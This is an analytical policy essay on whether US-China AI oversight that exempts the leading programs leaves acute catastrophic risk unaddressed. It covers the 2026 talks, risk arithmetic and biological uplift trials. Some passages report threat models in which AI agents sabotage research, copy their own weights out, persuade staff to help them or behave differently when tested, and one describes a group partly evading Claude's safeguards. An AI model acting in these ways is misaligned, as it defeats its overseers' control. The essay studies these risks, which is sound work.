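# Whether AI oversight that exempts the leading programs leaves catastrophic risk unaddressed

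## Proposals to restrain other actors and leave the leading AI programs alone

Governments try to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) through treaties, export controls, shared standards and standing talks, though much of this international oversight exists only as proposals. Some proposals would keep powerful AI models away from terrorists, criminals and weaker states without limiting the American and Chinese programs that build them. The United States announced a similar aim in May 2026, when it agreed with China to open talks on AI.

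Supporters of this approach think it is about the only thing two rivals can agree on, and that outsiders with powerful tools are dangerous enough to justify starting with them. Critics object that the exempt programs have the most capable systems, and so perhaps the worst accidents. Both views could be correct. How much such oversight would achieve depends on the kind of catastrophe: an attack by outsiders, a failure of control inside a leading laboratory, or deliberate harm by the exempt powers.

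### Who builds the models, and some terms

A frontier program is a company or state project that develops the most capable AI models of its time, including models it has not released. Chan notes in *AI risks from non-state actors* that American and Chinese laboratories develop the vast majority of the world's top models, and that the most powerful computing clusters are in the same two countries. In late 2026, the main American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and DeepSeek is among the best known in China. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the top Chinese models trailed their American rivals by about 3 percent on benchmark scores in October, down from about 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year.

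The part of the definition about unreleased models matters because a company can train a model, test it and have its own staff use it long before the public can, and may never release it. This in-house use is called internal deployment. A model can also be available to some outside users but not to the public. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, is a version of the company's Mythos model with safeguards that block sensitive questions about hacking and biology. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that in July the US government still restricted the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. Public products are therefore a poor guide to what the strongest existing system can do, and a rule about public products may never apply to that system.

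A third party is any state, developer, company, group or individual outside the frontier programs and the governments that host them. A non-state actor is a third party that is not a government, such as a terrorist group, a criminal gang or someone acting alone. Officials do not use "non-state actor" for Anthropic and OpenAI, although the literal meaning would include them because they are private companies.

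Acute catastrophic risk is the chance of mass death, or of a lasting loss of human control, from an event that unfolds within days to months. Slow social damage, such as gradual job loss, does not count. Such an event can result from misuse, in which a person or group deliberately uses AI to cause harm. It can also begin with misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims or methods its developers did not intend. Much misalignment is trivial, but it becomes loss of control when AI systems act outside human direction in a way that people cannot readily stop or reverse. That could start with a rogue deployment, in which AI agents run autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

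Nonproliferation is policy meant to stop a dangerous capability from spreading to actors that lack it. AI capabilities can spread in several ways. Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, then run and modify it. A developer can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, to gain some of the stronger model's abilities without obtaining its weights.

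### Four ways to exempt a program

An exempting regime is oversight that restricts third parties but places no binding limit on what frontier programs build or run internally. A limit is binding if the program cannot drop it without breaking a law or an agreement. A hotline between two governments is not an exempting regime on its own, because it restricts nobody. A program still counts as exempt if it must report accidents or filter questions about weapons on its public chatbot, as long as no binding rule limits what it trains or what it runs on its own servers.

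Rules can exempt an AI program by status, by naming the powers they do not apply to. American export controls on AI chips exempt the United States in this way. The most advanced chip that China may buy is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and only under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The controls do not limit what American laboratories buy at home. A joint US-Chinese regime of this type would exempt both countries.

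Exemption by target leaves out the leading programs without naming them, because the rules are aimed at other actors. In May 2026, for example, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that talks with China would work out common practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", as quoted by Semafor. A rule written for that purpose might require a frontier program to secure its models, but it would not restrict the program's own experiments.

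Sometimes the gap lies in the event that triggers the duties, which is usually public release. In November 2026 Bessent spoke of exchanging practices for testing advanced models "before their release". If the two governments made those practices law, a company could use a new model solely for its own research, for a year or indefinitely, without having to test it.

A carve-out exempts a subject, most often national security, from rules that otherwise apply to everyone. The European Union's AI Act, for example, does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A state project that built models only for an army would fall outside the Act, however capable the models were.

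These exemptions can overlap. Legislators can close a trigger gap by making oversight start earlier, at internal use or the start of training. An exemption by status is harder to remove because a great power must accept a limit on itself.

### The US-China talks of 2026

The US and Chinese governments had held few official talks on AI. Delegations met in Geneva in May 2024 without substantive result. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the fact that Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, and they say the conversation drifted to politics and trade. Later that year, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026.

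On 14 May, shortly after Anthropic's Mythos exposed major flaws in software that banks and other companies rely on, Bessent announced that the United States and China would set up a protocol to keep non-state bad actors from exploiting the most powerful models. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported that in the same interview Bessent said he did not want to "stifle innovation", called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead, and doubted that the talks would be happening if China were ahead. On this account, the protocol was never meant to burden the American programs.

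China confirmed a dialogue but not its restriction to non-state actors, which rests on the American account. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that China's foreign ministry described a "constructive exchange" on AI and an agreement to establish intergovernmental talks, without specifying their scope. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had said before the summit that the two sides should "check brakes before setting off". That sounds like a broader agenda, though the remark commits neither side to much.

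Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin. On 20 September he met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and said afterwards that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the round the first dialogue on AI and placed it under the two countries' existing trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

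The leaders met in Washington a few days later. On the morning of the summit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China took the same position. Hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi spoke of keeping the development of AI "always under human control". *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts these remarks with what the heads of two American frontier programs had asked of the UN Security Council the day before. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted governments to begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build systems for verifying each other's commitments. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for fast, shared incident reporting. Their companies stood to benefit from an exemption, yet they were asking for more rules than their own president would consider.

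The summit produced modest results. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists AI as its seventh item, which provides for a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with a further exchange in November, and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The White House announced the same two measures, using Trump's preferred name for the technology, "super intelligence". Neither government's wording, quoted in full in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), mentions non-state actors. China's own account of the talks did touch on the subject, as Xi proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, Stan (2026) reported in *‘Always under human control’*. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue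 amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

Bessent widened the agenda again in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. This agenda differs considerably from the May announcement, since pre-release testing concerns the frontier programs' own models and what they might do.

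Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urged both countries to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Back in Washington, Bessent reported that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement. Of everything announced in 2026, this comes closest to a limit on the two powers themselves, but it covers only how militaries use AI and leaves open what anyone may build. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Bessent added that it had "nothing to do with competition", and in the days before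 the meeting the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

By December, the agenda had expanded from keeping models away from outsiders to include incident warnings, testing before release and human control, particularly over military decisions. All of this consisted of exchanging views, notifying or affirming. The two countries had a channel and were talking, but neither government had announced a binding limit on its own development of AI or on the other's. The September texts did not include the protocol against non-state actors either, so an exempting regime in the strict sense was still only an aim.

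Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next", 2026) that incident notices help only once something has gone wrong, and that the natural next topic is what developers must do before they release a powerful system. This would put duties on the frontier programs, but the duties would apply only to models being released, not to those kept in internal use.

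### Why aim so narrowly

The collection that includes Chan's essay gives the most developed reasoning for the narrow aim. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Four participants in the dialogue wrote about misuse by non-state actors.

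Chan notes that for several hundred dollars, anyone can use models that reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and outperform all but the best human programmers. Small groups may therefore gain abilities that once required an army or a large state, with biological weapons the most worrying case. Chan argues that both countries have a reason to act because either could be attacked, and the means to act because their laboratories make most of the top models. Chan proposes common safety guidelines for deployed models, so that attackers cannot choose the least restrictive one, along with shared information about people who try to misuse models, and an emergency line. The line would help if a terrorist group attacked one country and made the attack appear to come from the other.

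Zheng Lefeng, writing from the Chinese side, states most explicitly that "the objective is not to constrain each other's AI development". Zheng instead wants governments to restrict non-state actors' access to the most dangerous capabilities and to the inputs that make them possible. For Zheng, this narrower aim makes cooperation seem feasible. The two countries distrust each other, and any deal on mutual restraint would raise the question of who gains from it. Both already have an incentive to prevent misuse by outsiders, so officials can treat that as a technical matter and leave the balance of power alone. Zheng does not think the two countries can manage it by themselves, because attackers would move to whichever jurisdiction regulates least. Zheng therefore proposes expanding the bilateral effort into a wider framework through the United Nations, modeled loosely on nuclear nonproliferation.

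Qi Haotian adds that cooperation should target specific high-risk uses, proceed in small, separate steps and avoid broad limits on the spread of AI, because such limits could hold back poorer countries. Michael O'Hanlon is more pessimistic. He argues that computers and biological laboratories are harder to monitor than weapons because they lack a large, distinctive footprint, which is one more reason to avoid a deal that requires mutual inspections. But he also doubts that action against outsiders can succeed while the major powers use the same technologies against each other.

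Together, these points make a decent argument about feasibility and explain why two rivals might start here. They do much less to show that outsiders are the greatest danger, but that was hardly their purpose, since the collection set out to address misuse by non-state actors. A reader can accept all of Zheng's reasoning and still think the worst risk lies in the development Zheng sets aside. Chan's guidelines are similarly limited, since they would change how the frontier programs' public products answer a question about pathogens but leave internal models alone.

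Other Chinese experts did want loss of control on the agenda. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects views from around the May summit, none of them official policy. Sun Chenghao, who works at the Tsinghua centre that co-hosts the unofficial dialogue, listed loss of control over AI agents, terrorist misuse and deepfakes as cross-border risks that the two countries should assess together. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University included loss of control in autonomous systems in a short list of high-risk issues to be managed through incident reporting, crisis communication and early warning. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and well-connected think tank in Beijing, warned that loss of control could set off nuclear, biological, financial and other crises, and argued that only China and the United States can lead the world towards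 a workable framework.

That is reasonable evidence that the narrow scope was not simply a Chinese condition, but it does not show that Beijing would accept limits on its laboratories. Cai also wrote that China would refuse to be "folded passively" into compliance frameworks defined by Washington alone. Bessent had said in May that the United States would put its own best practices and values into AI and "roll those out to the world". Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, thought a sweeping framework was unrealistic and preferred narrow topics where interests overlap.

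MacCarthy and Schonander, writing in July, would ask for even fewer commitments but allow a wider range of subjects. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hopes that talks might yield constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". MacCarthy and Schonander reject this because they think it would turn the dialogue into an arms-control negotiation, for which the trust does not exist. They want government specialists to meet regularly and compare methods for testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks or weapons, making it do what its users intend, and keeping it inside a safe environment. They would exclude export controls, Chinese access to American models, and pressure on China over its open-source models. The last exclusion is hard to reconcile with the original aim, because almost all Chinese models are open source and a non-state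 actor can download one.

Their model for any mutual understanding is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, in which each country affirmed a policy it held for its own reasons. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this acting in "parallel", and at a Brookings event in October he gave examples that go well beyond misuse. According to China Daily, these included evaluating loss-of-control risks, testing systems that may behave differently when they detect a test, and building sandboxes (sealed computing environments) that can hold such systems. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said at the same event that arms control was the wrong framework for now, partly because negotiators lack the data they would need.

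A program can be free of binding limits and still get some help with its own safety. If Chinese engineers learn from American ones how to build a better sandbox, the risk inside a Chinese laboratory may fall without any treaty, but that depends on the laboratory choosing to use the design and spend the time and money it requires. The parallel approach deliberately excludes any restraint that one side would adopt only because the other did. A laboratory might be willing to slow down, and its government willing to let it, only if foreign rivals slowed down too. An exchange of best practices cannot give the laboratory or its government that assurance. MacCarthy and Schonander allow that red lines and release restrictions might eventually enter the dialogue, once a gradual process has restored a minimum of trust, but they set no date.

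## Risks that grow with the number of actors and risks that need only one

Two rivals may find it easiest to agree on restricting outsiders, but whether outsiders pose most of the danger depends on how a catastrophe begins. Some catastrophes become more likely as more people acquire the means to cause them. Others need only one developer with one system, and could happen even if no outsider had access to a powerful model. Controls on outsiders can do a lot to reduce the first kind of risk, but much less to prevent a failure inside a single laboratory.

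### Easy, tempting and accidental destruction

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Most people would never build one, but in a large population somebody would, whether from hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity. Bostrom calls people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". A Type-1 vulnerability exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that this small group makes devastation extremely likely. He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or a drop in world output of more than half lasting over a decade.

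A technology that does more damage per use can threaten civilization even if it is harder to use. Bostrom compares two things that a team of five semi-skilled people might make in a year. If such a team could build one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, but if it could make a germ that kills billions from a single release, civilization would probably fall within a few years.

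In a Type-2a vulnerability, only a few powerful actors can cause the devastation, but they have reasons to do it. Had Cold War submarines been easy to track, for example, each superpower might have believed that it would survive a nuclear war only by striking first. Fear could then have driven fairly normal leaders to attack. (Bostrom's Type-2b covers many actors who each do a little damage, as with greenhouse gases. That harm is mostly too slow to count as acute.)

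Type-0 is harm that nobody foresaw. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb test to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. Some years earlier, the Manhattan Project had calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and it was lucky that the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation rather than that one.

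Bostrom then supposes that the scientists had found a 1 percent chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years to settle the matter. They might have tested the bomb anyway, for fear that Germany would get there first. Bostrom classes this as Type-2a because the incentives would cause a disaster that nobody wants. Of the paper's examples, this one is closest to the worry about frontier programs, where a laboratory might prefer to wait but believe it can't.

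The remedies also differ. Bostrom's remedy for Type-1 vulnerabilities is policing good enough to stop nearly every individual who prepares an attack. Type-2a vulnerabilities require the powers to restrain one another, and better surveillance at home may even make conflict between them worse. An exempting regime is roughly an agreement between two powers to police everyone else. It could help with Type-1 but would not change the two powers' own incentives.

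Bostrom leaves open whether any technology this dangerous remains to be invented. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubts that mass destruction will become easy and warns against relying too much on governance.

### Misuse, accident and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, start from the usual division of AI risks into misuse, where a person uses a system unethically, and accident, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. They think this division covers only the last step before the harm, so they add structural risk, which comes from the incentives and pressures around the people who build and use the technology.

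A self-driving Uber car killed someone in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision software. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because an oversensitive system would look bad next to competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was thinking of closing the unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

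Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that in many such situations the level of risk would hardly change if one agent behaved differently. This matters for oversight that exempts the leading programs, because restricting a terrorist changes what one agent can do, while competition between frontier programs is a property of the whole field. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of risks to whole societies, classifies risks in a similar way, by whose actions lead to the harm, whether those actors are unified and whether they act deliberately.

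Each of these categories can involve many actors or few. Misuse usually becomes more likely as more people gain access, but a single employee with access to an unreleased model can misuse it. Accidents can happen in a leading laboratory or in any of many small firms.

### The arithmetic

Suppose N third parties act independently, and each has the same small chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that a particular one does not is 1 − p, and the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N. So the chance of at least one catastrophe is

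1 − (1 − p)^N.

For M frontier programs, each with a yearly chance q, it is

1 − (1 − q)^M.

If the two groups are also independent of each other, the chance of at least one catastrophe from either is 1 − (1 − p)^N × (1 − q)^M. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses the same formula to estimate how long a civilization survives once many of its members can end it.

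In an example with invented numbers, 5 frontier programs each have a 2 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and 1,000 third parties each have a 0.01 percent chance. Each third party is 1/200 as likely to cause one as a frontier program, but there are 200 times as many third parties, so the two groups contribute about equally to the total risk.

| Invented scenario | From frontier programs | From third parties | At least one catastrophe in the year |
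|---|---|---|---|
| No regime | 9.6% | 9.5% | 18.2% |
| Regime cuts p by 80% | 9.6% | 2.0% | 11.4% |
| Regime removes all third-party risk | 9.6% | 0% | 9.6% |
| Regime cuts p by 80%, but q rises to about 3.6% | 16.6% | 2.0% | 18.2% |

The regime in the second row removes more than a third of the total danger without regulating any frontier program. But even a perfect version could not reduce the total below 9.6 percent, and a fairly small rise in q would cancel the gain. Such a rise is possible if the regime changes how the programs behave. *Beware delaying public deployment*, for instance, advises against delaying public release unless internal development also slows, because doing so could raise the risk of an AI takeover.

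The results depend heavily on the inputs. With 10,000 third parties instead of 1,000, the total would be about 67 percent, and the same 80 percent cut in p would reduce it to 26 percent. With 1,000 third parties, each a tenth as dangerous as in the table, the total would be 10.5 percent and the cut would reduce it by less than one percentage point. Nobody knows N, p or q to within a factor of ten, so the formulas can show what the disagreement is about but cannot settle it.

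Some published scenarios use a much higher q. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) borrows a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which three companies develop AI at full speed for 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. The paper also tries 25 percent, and describes both figures as scenario inputs, not estimates. If the risk is spread evenly over the companies and months, these figures correspond to a q of about 27 percent and 6 percent a year.

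Converting between periods like this is easier with hazards, which can be added across periods, unlike probabilities. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives the rule that a cumulative hazard H produces a probability of 1 − e^(−H). The paper, which deals with irreversible loss of human control, divides the hazard into two kinds. State hazard comes from existing models and builds up for as long as they are in use. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model, because nobody yet knows how it will behave. Step hazard depends on how far the frontier moves, so q would not be the same every year. It also arises mainly inside frontier programs, because those programs move the frontier.

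### What the formulas leave out

The most doubtful assumption is that the third parties' risks are independent. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that someone finds an easy recipe for mass killing this year. If someone does, each of the 1,000 third parties has a 1 percent chance of using it successfully, and otherwise they are harmless. The average p is still 0.01 percent, but the chance of a catastrophe is now about 1 percent instead of 9.5. An 80 percent cut in p lowers that only to about 0.9 percent, because if the recipe is found, someone will probably still use it successfully. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, guessing that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent. This weakens the case for the regime in the table, though less so if its controls also make the recipe harder to find.

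Frontier programs are not independent either. If five laboratories train similar systems by similar methods, they may all share the same flaw. At the extreme, they would behave like one program, with a combined chance of 2 percent instead of 9.6 percent. The two groups' risks are also linked, since a leak from one laboratory could raise p for a thousand outsiders on the same day.

The formulas also use the same p for every third party. *Who Should We Fear More* models a biological attack as a chain of steps that an attacker must complete, in a world with many weak actors and a few powerful ones. If an attack happens, the culprit is likely to be one of the powerful actors, despite their small number. But as the number of steps falls, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely source. An AI model that took over some of the steps would have this effect, and p would then rise most for the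 weaker actors, who are the hardest to monitor.

Finally, the arithmetic gives every catastrophe the same weight. That works in Sotos's model, which stops when civilization ends, but acute catastrophic risk covers a much wider range of harm. An attack that kills a million people counts the same as a loss of control that kills everyone, about 8,000 times as many. If loss of control would usually be worse, the frontier column should count for more than it does in the table.

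### Cases that are hard to classify

A small company could download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it as an agent that nobody can then stop. This is loss of control, but it belongs with the risks from third parties because it becomes more likely as more firms run such models. Oversight that exempts the leading programs could address it by forbidding them to publish dangerous weights, since that ban would not limit what they build or run internally.

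An employee of a frontier program could secretly use an unreleased model to plan an attack. This is deliberate misuse, yet it needs only one program. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, includes this among the dangers that tests before public release do nothing to prevent if staff already have the model. Keeping powerful models away from outsiders would not help either, because the employee already has access.

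The theft of a model's weights by a criminal belongs in both groups. The harm comes from misuse by a third party, but poor security at a frontier program makes the theft possible. METR points out that stopping the use of a model does not end this danger, because the weights can still be stolen. A regime that exempts the leading programs from other oversight could still require better security, but each stronger model would be more valuable to steal.

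Suppose, lastly, that a group with secret government support uses a public chatbot to carry out a cyberattack. If the sponsor is a small state, both the group and its sponsor are third parties. If the sponsor is one of the two exempt powers, the attack is deliberate harm by an exempt party, and the regime would rely on that power to police its own proxy. The attack could be identical in both cases, and investigators may not know who sponsored it. Qi Haotian, writing in the same collection as Chan, warns that state and non-state actors do not operate in isolation from each other, since models, talent and cloud services move between them.

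Negligence is also hard to classify. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one reader places unintended catastrophes caused by negligence somewhere between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah replies that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that many of the more than 1,600 AI risks in one catalogue do not fit a single category.

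To judge an exemption, it is more useful to ask who would have had to act differently to prevent the catastrophe. If a frontier program would have had to change what it trains or how it uses its models internally, a regime that exempts such programs has no binding rule that would have required the change.

### The argument against the exemption

The argument that an exempting regime leaves the most acute danger in place has four premises:

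1. A catastrophe can begin inside a frontier program before its models spread.
2. Controls on third parties do not reduce the chance of this.
3. No other safeguard reduces it enough.
4. What remains is a large share of the total acute catastrophic risk.

The first premise is only that such a catastrophe is possible. According to METR, it might start with AI agents inside a company sabotaging research, copying their own weights to outside computers or persuading people to help them, perhaps even during training. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a sudden loss of control as the work of a single AI agent that is competent enough to carry out a disastrous plan but need not intend the disaster. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter warning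 that capabilities could rapidly outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it. The letter shows that many insiders take the danger seriously, but it does not show how likely it is.

The second premise is true only if controls on outsiders have no indirect effect on the risk from the frontier programs. They have no direct effect, since denying a terrorist access to a model does not change what the model does in its developer's data centre. But they might reduce or increase the risk indirectly. An increase would make the premise wrong but strengthen the argument against the exemption.

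The third premise concerns the other things that might restrain a frontier program: domestic law, voluntary promises, fear of liability, and its managers' wish to stay alive. An international regime could reasonably leave a danger unaddressed if national governments already had it under control.

The share of the danger in the fourth premise has to be measured before the regime begins. In the table, frontier programs account for about half of the hazard before the regime and five-sixths afterwards, because the regime reduced the hazard from other sources. A critic cannot use the second figure, since any successful regime that exempts frontier programs would produce one like it. To conclude that the exemption leaves "the most acute danger" in place, a critic would also have to show that the frontier programs' share is the largest.

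Expert opinion gives the fourth premise some support. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. If governments and companies carried on as usual, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 at 21 percent from weapons and cyberattacks and about 17 percent from misalignment. With pragmatic safety measures, their estimates fell to 12 and 9 percent. By these estimates, misalignment is a large risk but not the largest.

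The figures are only a rough guide, because a loss of 100 billion dollars was enough to count as a catastrophe, the weapons category includes attacks by states, and misalignment could occur outside a frontier program. Saeri and colleagues also warn that the outcomes are probably correlated, and they did not ask for a combined probability. They mention forecasting tournaments that defined catastrophe much more strictly, for example as 800 million deaths, and produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent for 2030.

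Some people working on US-China relations think loss of control should come first. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe a trip to Shanghai and Beijing three weeks before the May summit. They presented loss of control to Chinese counterparts as a risk that neither country can manage alone, and came home believing there was a basis for structured talks.

### The case for putting outsiders first

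Defenders of the narrow approach can cite *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, which argues that bioterrorism has been rare and feeble mostly because the technology was too difficult, and that many people would want to cause a catastrophe if they could. If that is right, AI could add thousands of dangerous actors while the number of frontier programs stayed at about five. The priority would then be to keep biological weapons out of reach of poorly funded attackers, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

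Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, goes further and estimates how much a superintelligence would add to the risk. Sotos argues that a superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond human ability in almost every field, can do nothing without tools such as weapons or laboratories. Humans already control those tools, so its arrival adds one more actor to those who can end civilization. Suppose 3,000 molecular biologists could do so, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year. Civilization would then have an even chance of lasting 231 years, and adding a superintelligence with the same odds would shorten that period by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the period would be 23 years, and the superintelligence would shorten it by less than seven hours.

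Sotos also considers a far more dangerous machine, with a 5 percent chance per year of ending civilization. That would add about as much risk as giving 50,000 more people the means to end it, if each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of doing so. Sotos considers this human threat closer and more likely than a murderous machine. Existing risk also limits how much AI can add. If humans already had a 99 percent chance of destroying civilization within 20 years, no AI system could add more than one percentage point.

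The comparison depends on the number of people. Next to 3,000 biologists, a machine with a 5 percent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe would account for about 94 percent of the combined hazard by Sotos's formula, and the two risks are equal only at around 50,000 people. In an earlier paper, Sotos counted roughly 180,000 authors with at least five publications on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, as an upper bound on the number who could exploit a civilization-ending technique if someone found one. Nobody has shown that such a technique exists. Sotos also expected the near-term danger to come from narrow software used by people, but the strongest models of 2026 are general systems that can work for long periods on their own, which makes the distinction between tool and user less clear than it was in 2021.

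Part of Sotos's case still holds under a high estimate of q. If an AI system needs the same laboratories and suppliers as a terrorist, DNA screening and better-protected power grids would help against both. The second premise would then be partly wrong, at least for controls that secure the tools as well as access to the models.

A related objection is that more developers mean more places where control can fail. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that if systems able to assist AI research spread, more actors can do frontier development, and a coordinated pause becomes harder. Bostrom similarly argues that one careful pioneer does little to prevent accidents if many careless followers get the same technology. A laboratory that slowed down for safety would therefore gain less from its caution if third parties faced no controls. On this view, the leaders can be restrained later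 only if the followers are restricted first.

Defenders of the exemption can reply to the third premise that the leading programs are few, rich and easy to find. Their governments can inspect them, fine them or shut them down, and their managers have much to lose. None of this is true of an anonymous attacker who does not mind dying, and Bostrom argues that for sufficiently destructive technologies, deterrence would fail against such people even if they were certain to be caught. So it makes sense to save international effort for the actors whom ordinary law cannot reach. This is probably the best argument for the exemption, but it assumes that governments will use their power over their own laboratories. In Bostrom's first-strike example, the dangerous actors were also few, well known and afraid of dying, and their incentives still pushed them towards war.

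## Misuse by many actors

An attacker who does not fear punishment is a catastrophic risk only if they can also do enormous damage. In the past, doing that much damage usually took a trained team, a lot of money and years of work, which few groups outside governments could manage. The argument for restricting outsiders first therefore depends on how much AI changes what a small group can do.

### What AI adds to an attacker's abilities

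Uplift is how much AI adds to what an actor could do without it. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers attempts to misuse the company's Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026, investigators judge uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Uplift doesn't measure how dangerous an actor is. A virologist who already knows most of the answers may gain little from a chatbot and still be far more dangerous than a student who gains a lot but can't do the experiment.

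Part of the uplift is expertise, since a model can explain a method or work out why an attempt failed, and part is labour. Anthropic describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of software engineers while developing guided rockets and missiles. One copy of the model wrote code, another did research and a third reviewed the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests.

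AI agents can also make many attempts in parallel. Chan imagines hundreds or thousands of agents looking for weaknesses in a network and writing new code as they meet each defence. Parallel attempts help most where a failure uses up little time or material. A failed attempt to break into a computer may take a few seconds of computing, while a failed experiment can take days and use up materials.

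Other obstacles remain, especially for physical weapons. Attackers need materials, hands-on skill, a way to deliver the weapon and the will to use it. The group in Yemen test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Some of these obstacles may shrink too. Chan warns that AI could help attackers spread a pathogen, which would otherwise be a major bottleneck. Qi Haotian argues that the worst risks come from combinations, such as AI-assisted biological design combined with weak laboratory oversight and materials that cross borders easily.

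### Novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, ran the largest public trial of biological uplift in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, the participants worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. They had goals but no instructions, and the models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous questions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

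Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people who had the internet but no AI (6.6 percent). But the AI group did better on most of the individual tasks. In cell culture, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across the four main tasks, and for 21 of them, more of the AI group reached the step.

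Hong and colleagues then pooled the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. On these figures, AI may have slightly reduced the success rate or more than doubled it, but a tenfold gain is very unlikely.

The main result is only weak evidence that AI made no difference. The team had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

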